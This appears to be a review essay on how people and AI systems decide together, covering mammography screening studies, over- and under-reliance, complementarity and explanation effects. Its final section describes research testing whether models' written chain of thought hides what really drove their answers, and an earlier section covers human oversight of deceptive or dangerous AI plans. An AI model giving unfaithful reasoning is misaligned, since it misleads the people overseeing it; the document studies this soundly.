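# Opacity, brittleness and miscalibrated reliance: how joint human-AI decisions fail

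## How people and AI systems decide together, and three ways it goes wrong

A joint decision depends on both an AI system's output and a person's judgement of that output. Radiologists, pilots, lenders and programmers make such decisions every day. A good result requires an accurate system and a person who can tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

In Germany's breast cancer screening programme, for example, two radiologists read each set of mammograms (breast X-rays) separately, and if either finds something suspicious, a conference of radiologists decides whether to call the woman back for tests. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women screened from July 2021 to February 2023 at 12 sites where radiologists could choose to work with an AI system, Vara MG. A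 radiologist using it reads the images first. If she finds nothing and the system's score is very high, it shows an alert with the suspicious region outlined, which she must accept or reject. Radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts and accepted 1,077. The accepted alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses that, according to the study, the screening would otherwise have missed.

In the other 1,156 cases, the radiologist kept her first reading. Some of those women had no cancer, and rejecting the alert spared them a needless recall. Others may have had a cancer that the system had correctly outlined. Only two to three years of follow-up could show which women had cancer. A correct alert doesn't help a woman if her radiologist dismisses it, so the result depends on more than the software's accuracy.

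### Four arrangements

People and AI systems make decisions together in four main ways, which differ in who judges first and what happens if the person does nothing.

In most experiments, the AI gives advice and the person decides. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* (Ambinder, Paulbeck and colleagues, 2026) examined one such tool, Transpara, at Johns Hopkins in Baltimore. Transpara sorts each mammogram into low, intermediate or elevated risk and marks suspicious spots, and the radiologist is free to ignore it. Even optional advice may affect how radiologists work. The German software also tagged some examinations as "normal" in the radiologists' worklist. The radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on those and 30 seconds on untagged examinations, though part of the gap is presumably because the tagged images were easier.

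An AI can also prepare a whole action and wait for a person to approve it. AI agents, which use tools to carry out multi-step tasks with limited human direction, often work this way. For example, a coding agent drafts a change to a program, and a programmer approves it or sends it back. The programmer judges a finished piece of work, sometimes a long one, without having worked out her own solution.

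When a person monitors a system and can take over, the system acts unless the person intervenes. Autopilots are the standard example. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes how the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*'s automated navigation malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground.

Two decades earlier, Bainbridge (1983) had explained in *Ironies of Automation* why this arrangement is so hard on the person. Writing about industrial plants and flight decks, she observed that designers automate what they can and leave the operator the rest, including watching the automation. Vigilance studies had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour over a display on which very little happens. Engineers also install the computer because it decides better and faster than the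 operator, who therefore cannot check its decisions as they occur and can judge only whether they look acceptable. "The human monitor has been given an impossible task," she wrote. Operators also lose the skills they need to take over, because they rarely practice them.

The German alerts belong to a different arrangement, in which the person decides first and the AI then checks her decision, which stands unless the check changes it. Eisemann and colleagues argue that this order limits automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of checking for oneself, because the radiologist commits to a decision before any alert appears. Some checking systems can also act, such as a US Air Force system that takes control of a fighter aircraft when it is about to hit the ground. That system has a reputation for saving lives, according to the US National Academies' expert committee report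 *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), although it may also make pilots complacent.

The same software can be used in different arrangements. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested Google's mammography system in Britain's National Health Service. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, they list three roles for an AI where two people normally read each examination: it can assist the readers, read independently, or sort cases between one reader and two. Eisemann and colleagues also calculated that if no radiologist looked at the examinations tagged normal, the reading workload would fall by 56.7% and cancer detection would still be 16.7% above that of unassisted reading. Decisions about those examinations would no longer be joint, however, and nobody would find the 20 cancers that radiologists using the software did find among them.

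### Accepting and rejecting

In any arrangement, the AI is right or wrong and the person accepts or rejects its output, which gives four possible outcomes. The percentages below come from *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on AI advice, and cover trials where the advice came without an explanation. Acceptance of wrong advice includes every failure to correct it.

| | Person accepts | Person rejects |
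|---|---|---|
| AI right | Correct acceptance: 69.9% | Under-reliance: 30.1% |
| AI wrong | Over-reliance: 60.0% | Correct rejection: 40.0% |

Appropriate reliance means accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice. Participants in this experiment accepted about 70% of the right advice and 60% of the wrong advice, so whether they accepted advice depended little on whether it was right.

Radiologists in Strasbourg were better at telling correct judgements from wrong ones than participants in the advice experiment. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists acted as second readers for the mammograms of 220 women and could see the first reader's marks. The first reader was an AI in about half the cases and another radiologist in the rest. Each second reader's judgement of each breast counted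 as one reading, for a total of 1,760. The second readers upheld 1,246 of 1,314 correct first readings (95%) and 233 of 446 wrong ones (52%). The comparison between the two studies is loose because the tasks differ, the counts mix AI and human first readers, and cancer was far more common in the Strasbourg sample than in ordinary screening.

The 95% could also arise because a competent radiologist would often have reached the same answer unaided. The table does not distinguish relying on advice from merely agreeing with it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) describes the usual remedy, which is to record the person's answer before and after the advice appears. Suppose someone starts with a wrong answer, the AI offers the same wrong answer, and she keeps it. The simple table counts this as over-reliance, although the advice changed nothing. Schemmer and colleagues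 introduced a stricter scheme in 2023 that counts only cases in which the person and the AI initially disagree. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten used the simple scheme and ten the stricter one, so rates from different studies may not be comparable. Twenty of the 22 recruited novices, which limits how far their results apply to radiologists or pilots.

The categories are older than modern AI. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley divided people's dealings with automation into use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Use is the operator's voluntary choice to switch automation on or off. Misuse is over-reliance, which leads to lapses in monitoring and biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect of automation that could help, commonly because of false alarms. As an example of disuse, Bainbridge knew of a plant where the night shift switched to manual control unless managers were present. Abuse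 occurs when designers and managers automate a function without regard for the effect on human performance. It has no cell in the table, but it can promote both misuse and disuse.

False alarms are hard to avoid when looking for something rare. At Johns Hopkins, among women with no history of breast surgery or biopsy markers, 13.6% of the examinations that Transpara rated elevated contained cancer. About six in seven of those ratings were false alarms, so a radiologist who set most of them aside may have been relying on the tool appropriately. Wrongly rejecting an alert also has different consequences from wrongly accepting one, because it can mean a missed tumour. Of the 1,077 alerts that the German radiologists accepted, 873 ended without a cancer diagnosis. In 536 of those cases the woman was never called back, and in the other 337 she came in for tests that found no cancer.

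### Opacity, brittleness and miscalibrated reliance

Brittleness is a sharp loss of accuracy when cases differ from those in a system's training data. In 2022 the National Academies committee listed it among the limits of AI, along with perceptual limitations, hidden biases and the lack of a model of cause and effect. The committee said that a system performs well in situations its programming or training covers, but may over-generalise from what it has learned in new situations. Parts of the list are now out of date, such as the claim that AI has difficulty processing ordinary language, but systems still have trouble with unfamiliar cases.

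The usual trigger is distribution shift, a difference between the cases a system learned from and those it meets in use. Kelly and colleagues encountered this when they installed Google's system at two London screening services, without letting it affect anyone's care. They had chosen its alarm threshold using data from 2016, but the new images dated from 2023. The system flagged 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers. It still ranked suspicious images above harmless ones as well as before, but the threshold no longer suited the new images, and the team had to reset it after about two weeks.

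A system is opaque when its users cannot see how it produced an output, or whether the reasons it states are the real ones. The committee called machine-learning software opaque because people cannot easily inspect the features and logic it uses, and warned that biases may go unnoticed as a result. A written explanation does not remove the opacity if the reasons it gives played no part in producing the output.

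Reliance is miscalibrated when how readily a person accepts a system's outputs does not match how often those outputs are right. The person may rely on the system too much, too little, or the right amount on average but the wrong amount for one kind of case. The three failures can combine in that last situation, when a brittle system makes an error that the person accepts because its opacity keeps them from noticing and they trust it too much for that kind of case.

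The Johns Hopkins data show how these failures could combine. About a fifth of the 24,427 mammograms came from women who had had breast surgery or who carried a small marker from an earlier biopsy. Developers had largely validated such tools on other patients. Transpara still rated about 90% of cancers in these women as intermediate or elevated risk, much as it did in everyone else, but its elevated ratings included far more false alarms. An elevated rating meant cancer in 5.5% of the women with earlier surgery and 4.9% of those with markers, against 13.6% of the rest, yet the screen showed the same word for all of them. A radiologist who had learned from ordinary patients how often "elevated" means cancer would overestimate the risk in these women by a factor of about two and a half. This last step is an inference, because Ambinder and colleagues measured the tool's accuracy rather than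 how far radiologists followed it. Radiologists could also see the scar or metal clip on the image, whereas users of AI often have no such sign that a case is unusual.

Suppose a system is wrong on 50 of 1,000 familiar cases, and its user corrects 40% of the errors, the rate in the advice experiment above. That leaves 30 errors uncorrected. If the system moves to a new site where it is wrong on 150 of 1,000 cases, and the user still corrects 40%, 90 errors remain. To keep the number at 30, she would have to correct 80%, with no sign on the screen that anything has changed.

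Organisations often put a person beside the system to catch its mistakes, assuming that two judgements are safer than one. That holds if the judgements are independent, but the National Academies committee concluded that they are not, because people tend to start from the system's recommendation and then look for information that agrees or disagrees with it. The system's mistakes therefore pass into the human judgement that is supposed to check them. In several studies of flight planning and cockpit aids that the committee cites, people whose system was wrong were much more likely to err than people who had no advice (it gives a range of 30–60%). Those studies date from 1994 to 2001 and concern older decision aids, so the range is a poor guide to any current system, but the newer experiments also show that people's judgements depend on the system's recommendation.

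### Trust and reliance

People often say "misplaced trust" when they mean misplaced reliance. Lee and See distinguish trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour. They define trust as the expectation that an agent, human or automated, will help a person reach a goal in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Beliefs about a system shape trust, and trust shapes the intention to use the system, but people can act on that intention only if circumstances allow. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to engage it. Conversely, *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier work in which people accepted advice despite reservations about the system that gave it.

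People's reported trust in an AI only partly predicts how they use it. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' answers to a questionnaire on trust and reliance correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed the AI's recommendation, which leaves about 82% of the variation in behaviour unexplained. *AI as Teammate or Tool?* (Samu, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reviews 24 recent works. In one, conversational explanations raised trust and strengthened over-reliance at the same time. In another, on the alignment of medical images, people's decisions improved while their trust stayed level. A survey showing that users trust a system is therefore weak evidence about whether they will follow its next answer, and weaker evidence about whether they will be right to do so.

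Lee and See wanted people's trust in automation to match what it can do, and they called this match calibration. Statisticians use the same word for agreement between stated confidence and the actual frequency of being right. Trust above the system's capability is overtrust, and trust below it is distrust. Lee and See also asked for resolution, meaning that trust should rise and fall as capability does. Without resolution, trust that matches capability on average gives little protection. Someone who gives a 90% accurate system the right amount of trust overall, but the same amount in every case, will accept the one wrong answer in ten along with the nine right ones.

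## When a person and an AI together do better or worse than either alone

The accuracy of a joint decision depends on the AI's own accuracy (p), the person's accuracy when the AI is right (q1) and her accuracy when it is wrong (q0). Out of 1,000 cases, the AI gets 1,000 × p right, and the person's final answer is right on a share q1 of those. The AI gets the other cases wrong, and she rescues a share q0 of them. Adding the two parts gives:

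joint accuracy = p × q1 + (1 − p) × q0

If an AI is right on 80% of cases and people use its advice at the rates found in the previous section's advice experiment (a q1 of 69.9% and a q0 of 40.0%), the pair would be right on about 64%, far below the AI alone. People with those rates correct a larger share of the AI's wrong answers than they spoil of its right ones, but the AI gives four times as many right answers as wrong ones.

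A person working with an AI does better than the AI alone only if she corrects more errors than she introduces, which gets harder as systems improve. If a system is 80% accurate and she changes 5% of its right answers to wrong ones, she has to correct 20% of its errors to break even. If the system is 95% accurate and she still changes 5% of its right answers, she has to correct 95% of its errors.

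Researchers speak of complementarity when a pair does better than both the human alone and the AI alone.

### Why the amount of reliance is not enough

A person who can't tell right advice from wrong can't beat the more accurate of the two by mixing the AI's answers with her own. Suppose the AI is right on 90% of cases and she is right on 80%, and she takes its answer 70% of the time, regardless of which of them is right. Her accuracy is then 0.7 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.80 = 0.87. This is a weighted average of the two accuracies, so it can't exceed the higher one. Taking the AI's answer more often moves her towards 90%, but to exceed that she has to overrule the AI more often when she is right and it is wrong than when it is right and she is wrong.

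*Human-Algorithm Collaboration* (Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi, 2022) works through a medical example with two equally common kinds of case. The figures are losses, which measure error, so lower is better. The doctor gives her own view half the weight on average in both right-hand columns, but distributes that weight differently in each.

| | Doctor alone | Algorithm alone | Doctor trusts herself on the wrong cases | Doctor trusts herself on the right cases |
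|---|---|---|---|---|
| First kind of case | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.94 | 0.51 |
| Second kind of case | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.53 |

In the third column, the doctor does worse with the algorithm than either does alone. In the fourth, she comes close to the algorithm without beating it. She can beat it if their strengths differ more. For example, if the doctor's losses are 1.15 and 0.35 and the algorithm's are 0.20 and 0.80, their separate averages stay the same, but the weights from the fourth column give a combined loss of 0.45.

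A person and an AI can do worse together than either would alone, even when both state accurately how sure they are. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) proved this for yes-or-no questions in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*. In their setting, each party gives a probability that the answer is yes, and both are perfectly calibrated. A fixed rule then turns the two probabilities into one answer, for example by averaging them or following whoever is more confident. Unless the rule practically always follows the same party, it will be less accurate in some situations than the worse of the two.

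Two calibrated parties can still make bad decisions together, because calibration describes each party separately. Suppose a model gives 95% to each of 100 cases and is right on 95 of them, and a doctor disagrees with it on exactly the five it gets wrong. The model is calibrated, but it is wrong every time the two disagree, and a rule that follows the more confident party will follow the model. Such a rule is safe only when that party is completely certain, because a calibrated party who gives a probability of 0 or 1 is never wrong. Peng and colleagues therefore suggest letting one party decide and the other overrule only obvious mistakes.

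The theorem shows only that no guarantee holds in every situation, so averaging may still work well in most. Rules for combining their judgments can also do better if the two parties' errors are independent, or if someone has collected data on how both perform on the same cases. In most workplaces, the user of an AI system can't be sure of either condition.

### Opportunity, risk and the oracle ceiling

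How much a human and an AI could gain by working together depends on how their errors overlap. To measure this, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, define opportunity as the share of cases in which the human is right and the AI wrong, and risk as the share in which the AI is right and the human wrong.

The oracle ceiling is the accuracy of a hypothetical oracle that picks the right answer whenever either party has it. It equals the AI's accuracy plus the opportunity, or equally the human's accuracy plus the risk, so it exceeds the better party's accuracy by the smaller of opportunity and risk. Two judges who are each right 90% of the time have nothing to gain from each other if they fail on the same cases.

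The ceiling applies to choosing between two existing answers. People who discuss a question with an AI sometimes arrive at a third answer. In a trivia tournament described in *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), teams reached the right answer in 5.5% of cases where neither the humans nor their AI teammates had started with it.

Shi and colleagues measured the opportunity for people and AI to do better together than either alone on tasks that resemble overseeing AI, such as judging whether an AI agent's plan is dangerous or whether a model is being deceptive. They collected 35,613 judgements on 3,957 items from eight datasets, using 416 people recruited through the online platform Prolific. At least three people answered each item under each condition, and the researchers treated the most common answer as the human answer.

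Without assistance, the humans were right on 62.5% of items and Anthropic's Sonnet model on 65.3%. The humans were right where Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of items (the opportunity), and Sonnet was right where the humans were wrong on 15.5% (the risk). An oracle that always chose the correct answer when either had it would therefore have scored 78.0%. The result for Google's Gemini was similar, with a ceiling of 76.6%. A second AI was a less useful partner than a human. On the items held back for testing, the ceiling was 74.9% for Sonnet paired with Gemini, compared with 78.1–79.1% for either model paired with the humans.

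The team had looked for tasks with room for improvement, and excluded datasets on which a screening model scored 70% or more. That room is probably smaller in everyday use of a strong model. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, by an overlapping team (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues), compared people with GPT-5-mini, which outscored them by 19 points. The humans were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of items.

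### When help reduces corrections

Shi and colleagues also tested whether AI assistance improved the human judgements. In one condition, people saw Sonnet's three most likely answers in random order, each with a short rationale. Overall accuracy barely changed, but one of the two rates behind it rose and the other fell. In the table, the q1 figures and the assisted opportunity and ceiling are calculated from the published numbers.

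| | Without assistance | With three candidate answers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the AI is right (q1) | 76.2% | 83.5% |
| Accuracy when the AI is wrong (q0) | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Overall human accuracy | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| Opportunity | 12.7% | 7.1% |
| Oracle ceiling | 78.0% | 72.4% |

The formula gives 0.762 × 0.653 + 0.367 × 0.347 ≈ 0.625 without assistance and 0.835 × 0.653 + 0.206 × 0.347 ≈ 0.617 with it. With assistance, people were more accurate on the two-thirds of items that Sonnet had right and less accurate on the third that it had wrong. The gain has little value to anyone who already has Sonnet's answer. The loss matters more because people could add to Sonnet's accuracy only by correcting its errors. With fewer corrections, the highest accuracy that any later combination of the two could reach fell by more than five points.

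In a second condition, Gemini split each question into parts and people filled in or edited the answers. Their overall accuracy rose to 64.5%, but their accuracy on the items Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. An evaluator who measured only overall accuracy would have considered this a modest success.

Showing people alternatives did little to protect them when the model's first choice was wrong. On a dataset about lying by AI models, when the first choice was wrong but one of the alternatives was right, only 11% of people who picked a listed answer picked the right one.

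Shi and colleagues call these comparisons observational. They ran the conditions as separate studies in July and August 2026, and their records don't establish that participants were randomly assigned to them. They also compared both forms of assistance with the same unassisted group, so anything unusual about that group would distort both results. The assisted raters are unlikely to have been weaker in general, since they did better than the unassisted group on the items the AI got right. The researchers scored people against the model's separate benchmark answer, which may differ from what a rater saw on the screen.

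Software that chose between the human's answer and the AI's also missed most of the possible gain from combining them. Across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and pairing, even the best rule for each combination averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two alone.

### The average across experiments

The largest body of evidence comes from meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. The paper reports each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation, so that tasks with different scoring can be pooled.

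The human-AI pairs did better than humans alone, with a medium to large effect size of 0.64. But they did worse than whichever member was better alone, with an effect size of 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). On the measures the experimenters used, it would have been better on average to leave the task to that member.

The average combines two kinds of task with very different results. The pair scored 0.27 below its better member when people chose among fixed options, but 0.19 above when they created something, such as a text or an image. The 0.19 figure comes from only 34 comparisons and is compatible with no gain, but the difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work mixes parts that need human insight with routine parts that an AI can do, whereas in most decision experiments both parties make the whole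 decision, and one answer must be rejected when they disagree.

The result also depended on whether the human or the AI was better alone. The pair outperformed the human by 0.46 when the human was better, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. One of the included experiments used the same design for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time. People judging whether hotel reviews were fake scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to follow it every time. People identifying birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. By the formula, they must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors.

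Vaccaro and colleagues' explanation is that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the machine. Another, simpler reason may be that people favour their own opinions. The human made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems studied, so this tendency would keep joint performance close to the better member's when the human was better, but below it when the AI was better.

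Most of those experiments predate the wide use of generative AI. Two years later, the same three researchers used AI agents to find papers, read them and extract the figures. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. Human-AI pairs again did better than humans alone, by 0.53, and again did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.35. Leaving out eight outlying experiments reduces that shortfall to 0.20.

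Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons in the new analysis come from experiments that tested the AI alone, so the negative result rests on much less evidence than the positive one. Smaller experiments also tended to report larger benefits over humans alone, so the benefit may be overstated. The authors checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage of the automated process. Still, the two analyses agree in direction despite using different systems and experiments.

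The two sets of experiments differ on explanations. In the 2024 results, it made no significant difference whether the AI explained its advice, while in the newer experiments people improved more compared with working alone when it did. Assigning the human and the AI separate parts of a task in advance looks promising in both sets. Only three of the earlier experiments did this, too few to draw a conclusion, but in the newer set it was associated with better results by both standards. These are associations between studies that differ in many other ways.

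Medicine fits the general pattern, though the evidence is thin. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found ten eligible studies but could pool only two for diagnostic accuracy, and the resulting interval runs from a twelvefold reduction to a 33-fold improvement. *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial with 70 clinicians, is more informative. Clinicians scored 75% with traditional resources and 82% or 85% with an AI, depending on whether the AI or the clinician gave an opinion first. The AI alone scored 90%, but its lead over the assisted clinicians was not statistically significant.

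Some human-AI pairs do better than either member alone. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people who managed stock with a language model's advice scored about 10% higher than the better of the human and the model working alone. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, mixed groups of physicians and language models beat groups of only physicians or only models on more than 2,000 written cases. In Gor and colleagues' trivia tournament, 23 experienced players competed alongside 16 AI agents. The players gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, and the organisers had written questions on which each side's strengths could cover the other's weaknesses. Teams passed up correct advice in 3.9% of cases and abandoned a correct answer after wrong advice in 1.7%. The trivia teams had the advantages of expertise and different strengths, which were largely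 missing when ordinary participants judged hotel reviews.

### Too much reliance, or reliance on the wrong cases

When a person and an AI together do better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone, the person seems to rely on the AI too little, since following every recommendation would have given a better score. Yet researchers often find that most of the mistakes came from over-reliance. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) resolve this apparent conflict by separating how often a person follows the AI from how well they choose when to follow it.

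They look only at cases where the person's initial answer differs from the AI's, and define her reliance level as the share of those cases in which she goes with the AI. They then compare her score with three others. The baseline is the score from always following the better of the two parties. The benchmark is the score of a perfectly rational decision-maker who chooses between the two answers case by case, using all the available information. The third is the score of that same decision-maker when forced to follow the AI exactly as often as the person did.

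Suppose, as an invented example, that a doctor and an AI disagree on 200 cases. The AI is right on 120 and the doctor on 80, and the case files contain enough information to tell who is right in each case. Always following the AI gives 120 right answers, which is the baseline. A rational decision-maker would be right on all 200, which is the benchmark. The doctor follows the AI in 160 cases and is right on 130 of the 200. A rational decision-maker who had to follow the AI in 160 cases would accept all 120 of its right answers and 40 of its wrong ones, and so be right on 160. The doctor therefore falls 70 right answers short of the benchmark. Of these, 40 are reliance loss, because she followed the AI too often, and 30 are discrimination loss, because she followed it in the wrong cases.

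Guo and colleagues applied this to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered questions from the American law school admission test with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The pairs had scored higher than either the people or the AI alone, and Bansal's team suspected that over-reliance had kept explanations from helping further. The reanalysis confirmed that people followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this lowered their scores very little. Nearly all the loss came from poor discrimination between the AI's right and wrong answers. Helping those participants recognise the AI's mistakes could therefore have improved their scores more than telling them to trust it less.

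In a second experiment, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even the rational decision-maker barely improved on the baseline. The participants could not have achieved much complementarity however they behaved. Some failures in the literature may therefore reflect the choice of task rather than the way people use advice.

The split depends on what a rational person could have known. In the main analysis, Guo and colleagues treated each case as if its details revealed the right answer, which in effect sets the benchmark at the oracle ceiling. That inflates discrimination loss, since some of the AI's errors may have been impossible to spot at the time. The researchers repeated the analysis with a more cautious benchmark and report that their conclusions held.

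### Whether a pair has to beat both members

Complementarity is a natural standard when an organisation can choose between a person, an AI and a combination. If the combination does worse than one of its members, the organisation could use that member and save the expense of the other. But often it has no such choice. Where the law requires a doctor or a judge to make the decision, the AI alone is not an option, and the realistic comparison is with the doctor or judge working unaided. Vaccaro and colleagues accepted that comparison in 2024 for cases where legal, ethical or safety reasons prevent full automation. Donahue and colleagues likewise count a pair that improves on the human as a success even if it does worse than the algorithm.

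By that standard, the clinicians in the randomised trial did well, gaining seven to ten points. The AI's 90% is still useful to know because, if its lead over the assisted clinicians is real, keeping a person in charge lowers accuracy by that amount. Those who set the rule should be able to weigh that loss against what the person provides.

Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, argue that a pair should never be judged solely by whether it beats both members, even where automation is allowed. This test is relative, so an unskilled person and a poor system can pass it by being slightly less bad together. It leaves out legal compliance, accountability, and the time and effort that the gain requires. It can also conceal harm to particular groups. Donahue and colleagues proved, for their model, that whenever a pair beats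 both members, at least one group does worse than it did with the human alone. In their example of a pair that beats both members, the loss on the second kind of case rises from 0.35 to 0.46.

If the person's job is to catch the AI's mistakes, overall accuracy is the wrong measure in any comparison, because it can rise when a reviewer accepts more of the AI's correct answers but catches fewer of its errors. Some errors may also be far more serious than others. When Shi and colleagues had people judge detailed plans by AI agents, assistance improved their accuracy on the safe plans. But their accuracy on the unsafe plans fell from 89.7% without assistance to 81.2% with candidate answers and 84.9% with divided questions.

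## Opacity: why explanations often fail to reveal a wrong answer

A person can correct an AI's error only if she notices something that distinguishes the wrong answer from the right ones. Designers have long hoped that explanations would help, because a user who sees the system's reasons should be able to spot the bad ones. In most experiments this hasn't worked. People who get explanations tend to accept more of the AI's advice, including more wrong advice.

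### Three kinds of opacity

"Opaque" can describe three separate problems, and solving one leaves the others in place.

A model's computation may be unreadable. A large language model produces each word by arithmetic on billions of numbers, and nobody can yet follow that arithmetic as a series of reasons. Even for smaller models, engineers usually rely on software that only approximates what the model did, by estimating how much each input, such as a car's mileage, raised or lowered the output.

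The reasons an AI system gives for an answer may not be the real ones. If a language model is asked why it recommended refusing a loan, it will write a sensible paragraph about income and debt, even if other factors led to the recommendation. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer.

The output may also be too long or too specialised to check. A programmer asked to approve 4,000 changed lines might have a complete and honest account of them and still be unable to tell whether the changes are correct.

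Fok and Weld (2023) note in *In Search of Verifiability* that the full list of weights in a large linear model is readable and perfectly faithful, but no one could use it to check a decision by hand. A user can, however, check a route through a maze by tracing it with her finger, even if she doesn't know how the software found it.

### How a convincing explanation misleads

To tell right answers from wrong ones, a user needs a cue that is common with one and rare with the other. Fluency is a poor cue because language models write fluently whether they are right or wrong. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time and gives a sensible-looking explanation for 98% of its right answers and 95% of its wrong ones. A user who sees such an explanation should raise her estimate that the answer is right from 80% to about 80.5%. If she finds the explanation persuasive and raises her estimate to 95%, she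 will accept more right answers and more wrong ones, but she will be no better at telling them apart. Samu and colleagues call this rise in trust without better decisions a "fluency trap".

The best-known early evidence comes from *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020). The study recruited 1,626 people for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative, judging book reviews the same way, and answering the law school questions discussed in the previous section. The AI was about as accurate as the people in every task. Some participants saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which consisted of highlighted phrases for the reviews and a short written argument for the law questions.

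On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and the AI scored 84%. People scored 89% when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw an explanation of the answer. Explanations made no significant difference on the other two tasks either. For beer reviews and law questions, explaining the AI's preferred answer helped people when that answer was right and hurt them when it was wrong, so the effects roughly cancelled out. Better explanations didn't solve the problem, since the law arguments already came from a test-preparation book or the researchers, and a human expert's highlights on the reviews did no significantly better than the software's.

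The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about a book review, people who saw its explanation did about 5% better than those who saw only its confidence. Most people could judge those particular reviews correctly on their own, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants learned to rely on the AI less after seeing some obvious mistakes.

### Newer experiments

More recent evidence is mixed. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4, by then an old model. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and a scan. The ranges in the table reflect whether the explanation itself was right or wrong.

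| What the radiologist saw | Model's own accuracy | Gain over working without AI | Followed right diagnoses | Followed wrong diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses, each with a short reason | 65% for the first, 80% for any of the five | 2.5 points (not significant) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
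| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning did best, 7.2 points above those who saw a bare diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped them find the model's errors. The figures support this when the reasoning is compared with the list of five, but not with the bare diagnosis, since radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as without it. They also followed right diagnoses 94% of the time when the accompanying reasoning was wrong, so they can't have been using the reasoning as a strict test of the diagnosis.

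Some of the 7.2-point advantage may reflect better advice, because the step-by-step version was right on 16 of the 20 cases and the bare version on 15. The advantage remained after a statistical adjustment for this difference. It was not significant when the researchers kept only the cases on which all three versions were equally right or wrong, though that left out the cases where the format could matter most. The model alone outperformed every group of radiologists. The list of five resembles ordinary clinical practice, yet it was associated with the most over-reliance. Spitzer and colleagues suspect that a long list looks complete and discourages doctors from thinking of anything else.

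In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) studied why explanations have this effect. They asked 200 people to judge whether each of 12 used cars was worth more than $15,000, then showed them an AI's answer and let them change their minds. The researchers altered the AI's inputs so that it was right only half the time. A display showed 102 of the participants how each feature of the car had affected the AI's answer.

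People who saw the display rated the AI as somewhat more transparent. Those who rated it as more transparent also trusted its competence more and held it more responsible for the result, and both beliefs were associated with abandoning correct answers for the AI's wrong ones. With trust and responsibility held constant, transparency was associated with fewer such mistakes (a coefficient of −0.255). But the indirect association through trust and responsibility was positive and larger (0.428), so the net association was with more mistakes (0.173). Transparency had almost the same net association with abandoning wrong answers for the AI's correct ones (0.174), so people who found the AI more transparent followed it more often whether it was right or wrong.

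This is weaker evidence than a direct comparison of the two groups would be. The researchers randomised only the display and measured transparency, trust and responsibility in a questionnaire after the task, so the order of cause and effect is an assumption. The display itself correlated only weakly with harmful changes (0.105). Guessing car prices for a small payment also gives people little reason to feel responsible for the outcome.

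### Whether a model's written reasoning is its real reasoning

Most current language models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text can leave out whatever determined the answer, so it does not reliably solve the problem of opacity, even though the model often needs it to reach the answer on hard problems.

Researchers usually test this by planting a hint. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, did so with 12 models whose weights are public, using 498 multiple-choice questions:

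1. The model answers the question without a hint.
2. It answers again with a hint that points to a particular wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours it.
3. If the model switches to that wrong answer, the researcher counts the hint as having influenced it.
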